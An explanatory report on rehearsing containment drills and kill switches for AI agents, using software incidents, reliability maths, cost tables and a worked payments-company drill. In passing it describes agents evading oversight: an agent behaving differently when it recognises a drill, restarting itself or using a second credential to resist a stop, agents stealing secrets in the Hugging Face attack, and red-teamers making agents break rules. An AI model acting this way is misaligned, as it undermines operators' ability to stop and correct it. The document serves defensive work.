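Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a hidden fault in its trading software for seven years. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The fault had no effect until August 2012, when a faulty update switched Power Peg back on, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

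A control can also fail because the systems around it change. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how Facebook moves users' traffic out of a failing data centre. Before Facebook tested this regularly, its tools had often "atrophied" because they hadn't kept up with changes in other software and settings. The shop could have the same problem if it added a second payment company without connecting it to the stop command. The kill switch would work as before, but refunds through the new company would continue.

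Switches can become slower too. A post on tianpan.co argues that this happens because several teams own parts of the path a stop command takes. One team adds a cache to reduce the load on a server, another adds retries, and nobody times the whole path again. The post gives no data on how often this happens.

Good design can make some faults obvious. When a fail-closed switch such as OpenAI's Control Room breaks, staff notice immediately because their jobs stop running. But a fault can still go unnoticed if some part of the system never checks the switch.

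### The chance that a control fails when needed

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for how often hidden faults will matter. Suppose faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year, and the operator tests the control every T years and repairs whatever it finds. The probability that the control is broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). If an incident is equally likely at any time between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is:

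(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is about λT/2, because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests and remains until the next one.

With one fault every two years on average (λ = 0.5), the results are:

| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Approximation, λT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 2% |
| Three months | 6% | 6% |
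| One year | 21% | 25% |
| Three years | 48% | 75% |

The rate of 0.5 is only an example, and an operator can estimate its own rate from past tests. If two of eight quarterly tests found the switch broken, the estimated chance of a fault within three months is 25%, so λ is about 1.2 a year. Eight tests are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that yearly testing would be unwise.

The formula assumes that each test covers the whole control, that every repair works and that the fault rate is constant. The first assumption matters most. Suppose the shop's quarterly test can reveal only 80% of possible faults, because it stops the agent but never checks whether the agent's old tokens still work. The other 20% accumulate undetected, so the average probability of failure over three years is about 18%, three times what the formula gives for a full quarterly test.

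Faults also tend to follow changes, as Knight's did, so the rate isn't constant. An operator should test after each major change as well as on a schedule. The formula also doesn't cover staff who don't know when to use a working switch.

### Faults that inspection misses

The article *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual exercise in which Google deliberately breaks its own systems for several days. In the first one, Google tested a written plan for emergency communications, which told staff to join a conference call. Only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. During another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone heard the hold music.

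Other faults came from dependencies between systems. Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a data centre there. Some teams had planned to run their services from their own workstations, but the loss of the data centre broke the login system and locked most teams out. Staff in other offices were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that the simulated earthquake had affected. A team reviewing its own plan might have missed these faults because they were in systems that other teams ran.

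The same could happen with an AI agent. If the engineer has to log in through the company's identity system to use the kill switch, and the first step of the response is to take that system offline, the engineer can't use the switch.

Veeraraghavan and colleagues judged that moving real traffic revealed dependencies between services more reliably than analysing logs did, though they give no figures. *Automating chaos experiments in production*, by Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues at Netflix (2019), gives a general reason to expect faults in backup behaviour. Backup behaviour runs much less often than normal behaviour, so engineers have less evidence that it works.

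Inspection would still find many faults with less effort than rehearsal. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of Knight's update could have found the mistake that set off the trading. Meta, formerly Facebook, runs automated tests before each software release to check that its core control services don't depend on one another in a circle, which would stop any of them from starting. These tests have removed most if not all of the risk from such circles, according to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026).

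The second premise is therefore stronger for faults that involve several systems or teams than for faults inside one program. But inspectors can also miss a problem because they don't think to look for it. In 2011, Knight listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A drill that started with a malfunctioning router would have made Knight consider this.

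### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old feature, Power Peg, so the eighth server would run it as soon as the right kind of order arrived.

From 8:01 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

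Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, so detection wasn't the main problem. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't trigger an automatic stop, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and no clear rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

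The technology team therefore tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

This is strong evidence for the third premise. The staff were diagnosing an unfamiliar fault while Knight lost $10 million a minute, and acting on their best guess increased the losses. It is weaker evidence that a drill would have saved Knight. The SEC criticised the firm for missing controls and procedures, not for a lack of practice, and a written rule to disconnect the router above a certain limit might have been enough. A drill would at least have shown that no such rule existed. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying most of the findings.

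Facebook, by contrast, contained one of its incidents before finding the cause. A settings change crashed part of its search service in one data centre. Staff noticed within 2 minutes and moved the traffic elsewhere in another 7. Finding the cause took 20 minutes, so if they had waited for the diagnosis, users would have had problems for at least 22 minutes instead of 9. Facebook had tested this response many times, but it also had good software for carrying it out.

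Some incidents leave much more time. OpenAI's staff received a warning two weeks before its agents first stole secrets from Hugging Face. That was long enough to repair almost any switch, but the staff did not decide to use one. The third premise therefore applies best to agents that can do serious harm within minutes or hours. When harm is slower, a drill may help mainly by letting operators practise recognising when to stop an agent.

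### An outage that Facebook had never rehearsed

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) quotes the company's account of how the failure spread:

1. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. It disconnected all of them instead.
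2. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, lost contact with the data centres. They were designed to treat this as a sign of a fault and withdraw from the internet. All of them did, so nobody could reach Facebook's sites.
4. The failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers would normally have used to fix it. Technicians had to go to the data centres, where security procedures delayed their access to the servers.
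5. Once the network was back, a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems, because power use at some data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts.

Facebook had practised for the last of these problems in exercises it calls "storms", in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing its entire backbone, but the drills had taught staff to restore services and increase the load gradually. Facebook (2021) reported that they did so without causing another systemwide failure.

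Practice helped even though Facebook hadn't foreseen this failure, because a restart has many of the same steps whatever caused the shutdown. The drills apparently helped much less with the loss of remote access, which caused part of the delay. The evidence that the drills helped is Facebook's own assessment, and nobody can know how the restart would have gone without them.

Another incident at Meta shows why it helps to practise using emergency tools. After an update, a bug made the program that manages jobs in one data centre stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs stored information the program needed, so the program stopped too, and engineers couldn't reverse the update in the usual way. They restarted the program with a separate recovery tool that Meta had already tested. In *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) say they believe the incident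 would have been substantially worse without that preparation.

Meta already had automated checks on its recovery tools, but its engineers rarely used the tools themselves and might have made mistakes under stress, so the company introduced regular, mandatory team drills. An operator of AI agents likewise has to test both whether the switch works and whether the person on duty at 3 a.m. can use it.

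### What the companies have measured

Some evidence suggests that practice improves results, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Facebook's first tests, which moved traffic only from its web servers, took more than 10 hours and set off failures that affected its services. Facebook can now move the same kind of traffic in about 10 minutes, and all user-facing traffic in under 40. It has run hundreds of tests and used the system in more than 100 real incidents.

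But over the same period Facebook built Maelstrom, the software that carries out these moves. Much of the gain comes from handling many services at once. Facebook calculated that moving all user-facing traffic one service at a time would take 6.6 times as long. Engineers learned from the tests what to improve in the software, so some of the gain may also come from practice, but the figures can't show how much.

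The number of people at Google who found the emergency plan during a drill also rose, from one to more than 100. This shows that staff got better at one part of the drill, and the first drill may have helped simply by making them aware that the plan existed. *Weathering the Unexpected* doesn't compare Google's real emergencies before and after the programme began.

Netflix uses a stronger experimental design. In one example, it tests whether people can still watch videos if the service that remembers their place in a film fails. The software randomly selects 1% of users to experience the failure and another 1% as a control group, then compares how many videos each group starts successfully. Because the selection is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the failure caused it.

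Netflix's experiments can show that it survives a particular failure, but not that running them makes its outages fewer or shorter. An operator with many teams could test the value of practice more directly. It could randomly choose half the teams to practise stopping their agents for six months, then give every team the same unannounced drill and compare how quickly the two groups stop their agents.

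Engineers' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter either. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 blog posts and similar sources on deliberate failure testing, 32 of them published by companies that sell software. The review sorted the advice into ten concepts, such as automating experiments and limiting their impact, but did not measure whether following the advice reduced outages.

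All of this evidence concerns ordinary software. AI agents can start other agents and leave working credentials behind, so an operator shouldn't expect to match Facebook's times. But hidden faults are at least as likely, because an agent's kill switch depends on the same kinds of gateways, caches and login systems.

### Comparing the cost of drills with the losses they avoid

The fourth premise depends on the operator's own numbers. Let N be how many times a year the operator needs the control, L the extra harm if the control fails and C the cost of one drill. The average yearly cost is then:

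N × L × probability of failure on demand + C/T

Suppose the company with the supplier-payment agent needs to stop it once every two years, and a failed switch would cost an extra $2 million. N × L is then $1 million a year. A drill takes $8,500 of staff time and has a 1% chance of causing a one-hour outage. In a 2024 survey cited by Fossati and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the average cost of an hour of server downtime at between $301,000 and $400,000. At $350,000 an hour, the outage risk adds $3,500, so each drill costs $12,000 on average.

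| Time between drills | Average yearly loss from a failed control | Yearly cost of drills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $482,000 | $4,000 | $486,000 |
| One year | $213,000 | $12,000 | $225,000 |
| Three months | $60,000 | $48,000 | **$108,000** |
| One month | $21,000 | $144,000 | $165,000 |

The table again uses λ = 0.5. Quarterly drills have the lowest total cost (in bold). Monthly drills make the control more reliable, but the extra drills cost more than they save.

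When λT is small, the best interval is approximately:

T = √(2C / (λNL))

For this company, the interval is about 11 weeks. The interval grows with the square root of a drill's cost, so a drill that costs four times as much should take place half as often. tianpan.co also recommends quarterly drills as a rule of thumb, but operators with different costs should choose different intervals.

The shop has much less to lose. If a failed switch would cost it an extra $8,000 once every two years, even a perfect switch could save it only $4,000 a year, so a $12,000 drill would be a waste of money. But one engineer might stop the agent, check that it has stopped and restart it for $50 of working time. At that price, the best interval between tests is about 12 weeks. A small operator should usually run short, cheap tests rather than skip them.

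N is the least certain number because few operators have had enough incidents to estimate it, but the company can calculate the value of N below which its decision would change. Moving from yearly to quarterly drills costs an extra $36,000 a year and lowers the probability of failure by about 15 percentage points. If L is $2 million, quarterly drills are worthwhile if the company expects to need the switch more than about once every eight and a half years.

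### When a drill causes the damage

Drills have caused losses. Google's exercises involve hundreds of staff for several days, and they have led to accidental outages and some lost revenue. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011. Nobody had made sure that the test's artificial data was gone, and on Monday morning one of the firm's trading desks was still using it to offer prices automatically.

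In response, Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. For the same reason, the shop should end a drill by confirming that it has removed any fake refunds, test accounts and temporary permissions. It also needs to restart the agent as carefully as it would after a real incident.

The argument still holds despite this objection, but the objection limits how an operator should begin. Meta wanted to know whether it could cope if a whole region of data centres lost power without warning. It first tested parts of the problem separately, in new regions not yet in use and in copies of working ones. It then cut power to its newest and smallest working regions before doing the same to large ones.

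Netflix also runs its experiments only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are available, and they can't affect more than 5% of traffic in any region. The software ends an experiment early if too many customers have problems. Netflix's monitoring data was typically five minutes old, so engineers added a source that updates every second. An operator that can't quickly tell whether a drill is causing harm should use a test copy of the agent until it can.

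A live drill is also pointless if the operator already knows the control will fail. Google excuses services with known weaknesses from a test and counts them as having failed it. If the shop knows its switch is disconnected, it should connect the switch before running a drill that stops its real agent.

### False confidence and unrealistic scripts

A successful drill can make an operator too confident. In the earlier example, the quarterly test couldn't reveal 20% of possible faults. After three years, the switch would have a 26% chance of having one of these faults, even right after passing its test. Staff who saw twelve passes in a row might believe the risk was close to zero.

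Operators may overestimate their abilities. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a WanAware survey of IT leaders in which 90% were confident they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could work out within minutes what those agents had affected. The survey recorded opinions, and WanAware sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. A timed drill would measure what an operator can do, provided the operator also records what the drill left out.

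Planners tend to write drills around failures they already understand. Google had been running its exercises for some time when Hurricane Sandy hit the US east coast in 2012. Krishnan, who led the exercises, told Network Computing that the storm exposed many gaps Google hadn't addressed, and that some of its planned solutions turned out to be "somewhat contrived".

Google makes its drills less predictable by keeping important people out of them. In one, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel without its usual approvers. Nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card. A script with only the step "buy more fuel" would not have revealed this problem.

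Facebook's experience in 2021 suggests that a drill doesn't have to match the disaster exactly. Staff can practise actions that many incidents require, such as cutting off inference, revoking credentials and restarting safely. The objection does limit what an operator can conclude from a drill. A team that has stopped one misbehaving refund agent in four minutes has shown that it can carry out those steps, but not that it would recognise a different kind of misbehaviour or stop 700 agents in the same time.

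### Agents that recognise a drill

An agent might behave differently if it can tell it is in a drill. For example, it might stop misbehaving as soon as the drill begins, or not try to start a replacement for itself.

Much of a drill does not depend on the model's intentions. A gateway takes the same time to block a call whatever the model intended. The shop can replace the agent with a simple program that sends harmless calls under the agent's identity, and if those calls continue after the engineer presses the switch, the switch is broken.

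The objection is more serious when the operator wants to know whether a monitor would notice real misbehaviour, or whether an agent would interfere with a stop. A drill with a cooperative agent can't answer either question. The operator can test the monitor on records of past misbehaviour and have a program in the drill imitate interference by restarting itself or using a second credential. These tests cover only the tactics that staff have thought of. A drill is therefore better evidence that a control works than that a capable agent couldn't get around it.

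### Spending the money on prevention

An operator could instead spend the money for a drill on preventing incidents. Prevention would have cost Knight little, because a second technician could have checked the eight servers in far less time than a drill would have taken. Operators should fix known weaknesses that are cheap to repair before they pay for drills.

After that, the choice between more drills and better safeguards depends on how much loss each would prevent. Suppose the supplier-payment company already holds yearly drills and has another $36,000 a year to spend. Quarterly drills would save it about $153,000 a year. If better safeguards could halve the number of incidents for the same price, they would prevent about $107,000 a year in losses from failed switches, plus half of the harm that incidents do even when the switch works. The safeguards would be the better choice if that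 harm averaged more than about $186,000 per incident.

The company may not have to choose between safeguards and drills, since both are worth paying for in this example. Each is less valuable once the company has the other, but if it buys the safeguards first, quarterly drills would still save about $77,000 a year and cost $36,000.

Prevention also has limits. IT Brew reported that in a recent project for a professional services firm, testers from Scale AI got agents to break their rules 68% of the time over a long task. The testers were trying to make the agents fail, so ordinary use should produce far fewer violations. Still, a firm in that position has reason to improve its safeguards and to practise responding when they fail. If the agents can't do serious harm, it should spend more on the safeguards and keep the drills short.

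## How to run and measure a containment drill

A drill can be as simple as a two-hour discussion or as demanding as stopping a real payments agent during working hours. A discussion is safe and takes little effort, but it can't reveal a broken switch.

### Tabletop, functional and live drills

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes three formats. A tabletop exercise is a discussion led by a facilitator, and usually lasts two to eight hours. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. In a test, staff check whether a system works, preferably the one the organisation uses every day. They might cut its power, for example, and see what happens.

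The guide separates exercises, which mainly concern people and plans, from tests of equipment. A live containment drill combines the two.

| Format | Example | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Staff discuss who would stop a payments agent on a Sunday | Unclear authority, missing phone numbers, contradictory instructions | Broken switches, slow caches, forgotten credentials |
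| Functional | An engineer revokes a token in a test copy of the system | A control that doesn't work, or that staff don't know how to use | Differences between the test copy and the real system |
| Live | An engineer cuts off the real agent's accounts while they carry only harmless payments | Unlisted credentials, and other services that fail along with the agent | Problems nobody thought to include |

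Operators should normally hold them in that order, so that they settle who may stop a real service before they interrupt one. NIST recommends that senior managers and operational staff hold separate tabletop exercises first and then a joint one. The joint session matters for agents because an engineer and a manager may each expect the other to order the stop.

Operators should repeat live drills. According to GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*, an organisation that hasn't used its stop control since acceptance testing, when it took delivery of the system, doesn't know whether it still has one.

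### Preparation

Saul, of Amazon Web Services, says customers often improvise containment during an incident and sometimes do more damage than the attacker, though he gives no figures. They might stop an agent without working out what depends on it and corrupt data that other systems need, which could also happen in a drill.

Preparation therefore starts with an inventory of agents and their credentials. For each credential, the inventory should list who issued it, what it can reach, what else uses it, how to revoke it and how to confirm that it no longer works. Saul also recommends giving each one a human owner who understands both the technology and the business.

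The operator then needs a containment decision tree, which sets out the options, what each would cost and who may accept that cost. Saul includes the cost of doing nothing, which people easily overlook because nobody has to approve it. The company with the supplier-payment agent might use this one:

1. **Do records outside the agent explain the alert?** If so, let the agent continue and write down why. If not, or if it is unclear, go to question 2.
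2. **Can the agent send money, delete files or contact outsiders?** If so, the on-call engineer switches it to read-only mode. This costs about $5,000 if the alert is false. Doing nothing costs about $10,000 a minute if the alert is real. If the agent can do none of these things, staff have 30 minutes to explain the alert before they pause it.
3. **Does independent evidence confirm the problem, or does activity continue in read-only mode?** If so, stop the agent completely. This costs about $40,000 if the alert is false. The finance manager must approve it, but the engineer may go ahead alone after five minutes without an answer.

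A live drill also needs limits. The company could restrict every payment to $1, send the money only to its own bank account and end the drill if any other service fails for 15 minutes. A drill director who isn't taking part should watch these limits and be able to abort. The abort must not rely on the control that staff are testing, or a broken control could prevent the director from ending the drill.

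Staff need an agreed phrase, such as "real incident", that ends the drill if a genuine problem appears. The director should also warn the payment company, whose fraud team might otherwise freeze the account.

Operators should also check their investigation tools. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, the commercial AI models it tried refused to help because the evidence contained real attack code, GovInsider reported. The team used a model on its own computers instead. An operator can test for such refusals beforehand by giving its tools the logs of an old attack.

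### The stand-down drill

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (Homeland Security Newswire, autumn 2026) calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. The article says organisations should run the drill with agents working as a team, and give them no access to their systems until they pass. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, where testing the agents one at a time could have missed what they would do together.

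Both checks are necessary because an idle agent may still have a working key, and an agent that has lost its keys may still be running and looking for another way to get access.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece by a behavioural scientist who runs a risk consultancy, gives a more detailed procedure:

1. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes. They include a notice waiting to go to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue.
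2. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent gave to other agents have ended, and the logs recorded what happened.

Tsipursky adds a separate test in which the agent summarises a document containing hostile instructions. This measures resistance to prompt injection, so an agent could pass and still be impossible to stop.

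After the stop, staff should watch for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled jobs or retries, or inspect the schedules directly. A ten-minute check would usually miss a job that an agent had set to run every night. Staff can also send the agents a new task and confirm that nothing happens.

Evidence that an agent has stopped should come from the systems that receive its requests, such as the payment company, the email service and the login server. The agent's own statement that it has stopped may be wrong even if the model isn't being deceptive. For example, a coordinating agent might not know that its sub-agent is still working. The operator's dashboard can also be wrong if it marks an agent as stopped when it sends the command rather than when the command takes effect.

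Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military AI, similarly calls for records that the agent can't alter and argues that control should be considered "unverified" if records are missing. In a drill, an operator that can't get the email service's log should therefore mark that part as unverified rather than passed.

Outside records can also be inaccurate or incomplete. If the payment company's clock is two minutes slow, a payment made just after the stop order will seem to have come before it. Staff can correct for this by sending each system a marked request at a known time before the drill. They should also check the network's logs, because an agent may have contacted a service that isn't on anyone's list.

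### A drill at a payments company, minute by minute

Suppose the supplier-payment agent has two sub-agents. One drafts payments from invoices, and the other emails suppliers to confirm that the company has paid them. For the drill, simple programs replace all three agents but use the agents' real accounts and keys. Every payment is $1 to the company's own account, and every email goes to an address the company owns. Staff handle urgent invoices by hand.

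The on-call engineer knows a drill will happen this month but not when. The director has told the finance manager not to answer the phone.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The payments program starts paying invoices with newly changed bank details, one a minute |
| 10:04 | A monitor raises an alert after the fifth payment. Some suppliers really have changed banks this month, so it could be a false alarm |
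| 10:07 | The engineer traces the payments to the agent |
| 10:08 | The engineer phones the finance manager and gets no answer |
| 10:10 | The engineer orders read-only mode, just after the 11th payment leaves for the payment company |
| 10:11 | The tool gateway starts refusing payments. The engineer copies the agents' memory and unfinished work |
| 10:12 | The engineer checks the supplier register and finds no requests to change these bank details |
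| 10:13 | After five minutes without an answer, the engineer orders a full stop and revokes all five credentials in the inventory |
| 10:14 | The company's dashboard lists all three agents as stopped. The supplier portal, a website where suppliers check their invoices, goes down |
| 10:15 | The 11th payment goes through while the engineer is still looking for its reference number |
| 10:18 | The engineer checks the email service's log and sees that confirmations are still going out, one a minute |
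| 10:22 | The engineer finds and cancels a sixth credential, a key issued by the email service |
| 10:25 | The engineer quarantines the agents' notes and holds eight draft payments |
| 10:27 | The portal comes back with an account of its own |
| 10:45 | Staff begin testing the repaired controls |
| 11:00 | The finance manager, now available, and the head of security approve a restart |
| 11:05 | The agents restart, with a person approving each payment |
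| 11:25 | Normal service resumes |

The planners arranged the ambiguous alert and the absent manager, but the other problems were real. The email agent bypassed the gateway and contacted its service directly, so read-only mode had no effect on it. Revoking the listed credentials didn't stop it either, because its key wasn't on the list. The engineer found this fault only by looking at the email service's log, because the dashboard didn't show it.

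The portal failed because it shared a database account with the agents. The company could have prevented this by listing everything that used the account. It could also have cancelled the 11th payment if the gateway had saved the payment company's reference numbers somewhere easy to find.

The manager's absence did little damage because the engineer could order read-only mode without approval. If the engineer had needed approval and had waited the full five minutes for it, three more payments would have gone out.

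The drill also suggests adding an automatic switch to read-only mode at the first alert. If the average real payment were $10,000, the 11 payments would have cost $110,000, and the switch would have limited the loss to about $50,000. Each false alarm would cost $5,000, so whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

NIST recommends a group discussion after an exercise, followed by a written report. The company should give each fault an owner and a deadline, then repeat the part that failed. It should expect a real restart to take much longer than the one in the drill, because staff would first have to find out why the agent misbehaved.

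### What to measure

The company can score the drill on seven measures, using the receiving systems' records wherever possible.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | From the first harmful action until someone knows that an agent is responsible | 7 minutes |
| Time to decide | From recognition until someone orders a restriction | 3 minutes |
| Time to cut off | From that order until no further harmful action is possible | 12 minutes |
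| Actions completed after the order | Count them in the receiving systems' records | 12: one payment and 11 emails |
| Credentials still working | Try every known credential from a separate program after the full stop | 1 of 6 |
| Harm to other services | Record outages and errors elsewhere | Portal down for 13 minutes |
| Time to restore | From the first restriction until normal service | 75 minutes |

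The first three intervals add up to 22 minutes, which is the time to contain. An observer has to write down when and why staff made each decision.

The company should also time each kind of harm separately. New payments stopped within a minute of the order, while emails continued for 12 minutes. An overall figure of 12 minutes would make the payment control look slow.

The time it takes to stop an agent is of little use without a limit to compare it with. If the company can tolerate a loss of $100,000, it has to stop the agent before the 11th payment, so it narrowly failed this drill. A company whose agent only drafts reports could take an hour to stop it without losing anything important.

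Eurasia Review warns that an average can hide an occasional delay long enough to miss a critical deadline. Suppose a team takes two minutes to contain the agent in each of nine drills and 62 minutes in the tenth. The average of eight minutes sounds acceptable, but if a real incident cost $10,000 a minute, a 62-minute response would cost $620,000. The company should report the slowest result and its cause alongside the average.

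### Better scores without better preparation

A team judged by these numbers can improve them without getting better at containment. The easiest way is to change what counts as the end. If the company stopped the clock when its dashboard listed the agents as stopped, the time to cut off would fall from 12 minutes to 4. If it left the email agent out of the drill, the time would fall to 1 minute. The company should set its definitions before the drill and have someone outside the team check the records.

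Scoring drills on speed alone also rewards staff for stopping everything. Suppose the company runs ten drills and four of the alerts are harmless. A team that orders a full stop at every alert would decide almost instantly, but its four needless stops would cost $160,000 in real life. Letting the agent continue should be the right answer in some drills, and the score should count needless stops as well as missed ones.

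The effect of repeating a scenario is harder to notice. After three drills with the same email key, the engineer will go straight to the email service, and the time to contain may fall from 22 minutes to 8, partly because the company has repaired a fault and partly because the engineer has memorised the answer. If the same team then takes 20 minutes with a scenario it hasn't seen, most of the improvement came from familiarity. Operators should record results for new and repeated scenarios separately.

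Operators can make drills less predictable by changing the agent, the type of alert, the missing person and the control that fails. Someone outside the team should choose the combination. Timing matters too, because staff who know that a drill starts at 10 a.m. on Tuesday will be at their desks with the instructions open. SANS, which sells security training, says that during an agent attack in July 2026, alerts arrived at the wrong severity over a weekend and nobody on call was paged. A drill on a weekday morning could easily miss that fault.

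SANS also suggests shorter checks that are hard to rehearse. A manager picks a service account at random and times how long staff take to list what it has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. SANS also asks how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did this for real. Finally, it asks whether teams have practised handling two serious incidents in the same week, since this would reveal a plan that depends on one engineer for both.

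Surprise drills may lead staff to mistake a real incident for another exercise, so they must treat every alert as real until the director says otherwise. Operators should announce a team's first live drill, because people who have never used the controls are more likely to break something. Later drills can take place without notice within an agreed period, as long as the director and the affected suppliers are informed.

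### What existing exercises have covered

Most public exercises have dealt with decisions and coordination rather than how quickly an agent can be stopped. In one, a tabletop exercise run by CISA in June 2024, US officials and companies jointly simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system for the first time. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said such an attack would need a different response plan from an ordinary hack. The scenario involved an outside attacker, so it didn't cover an agent that goes beyond its task unprompted.

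In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-playing exercises. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides, describes one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The slides report no results. The exercise concerns a faulty judgement rather than an agent taking actions, but people face a similar problem because they have to decide whether to keep using a system before they understand what is wrong with it.

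Brennen recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. In-Q-Tel's list of topics for an incident policy includes when to watch a system and when to intervene. A tabletop drill could test that choice by revealing the evidence slowly.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulation of a larger crisis, in which participants advised the US president on a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. This is a good reason to prepare measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as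 cutting off affected accounts. But participants discussed policy and operated no controls, so the exercise didn't test whether such measures would work.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also included containment in a simulated AI crisis. Its *Responding to the Unknown* quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. That is one person's impression, but a 2025 RAND study of AI loss of control by Somani and colleagues found a similar gap, with no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The study, which did not include a drill, recommended that developers write rules for raising the alarm and regularly train staff to use them.

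The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample plan that makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer responsible for doing it, after consulting legal staff. The framework also recommends tabletop exercises and simulations. An operator that adopts this plan should hold at least one drill in which the commander and the lawyers are unavailable, because waiting for either could delay taking the model offline.

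The report on NIST's May 2026 workshop, Internal Report 8621, mainly sets out future work. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans a community of organisations that could hold tabletop exercises and share lessons. It also reported plans for a task group on monitoring and containing agents, which would include organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. If the group's members agreed on when to start and stop timing a drill, and published their slowest results as well as their best, other operators could judge whether a result of 22 minutes is good or bad.
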